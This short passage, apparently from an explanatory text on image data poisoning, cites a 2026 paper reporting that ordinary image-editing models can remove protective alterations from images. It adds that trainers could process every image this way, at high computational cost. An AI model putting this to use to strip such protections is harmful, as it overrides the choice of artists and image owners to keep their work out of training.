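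*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove the alterations. Trainers may therefore be able to run every image through such a model without first detecting which ones are poisoned, although this would take a lot of computation for a large collection.
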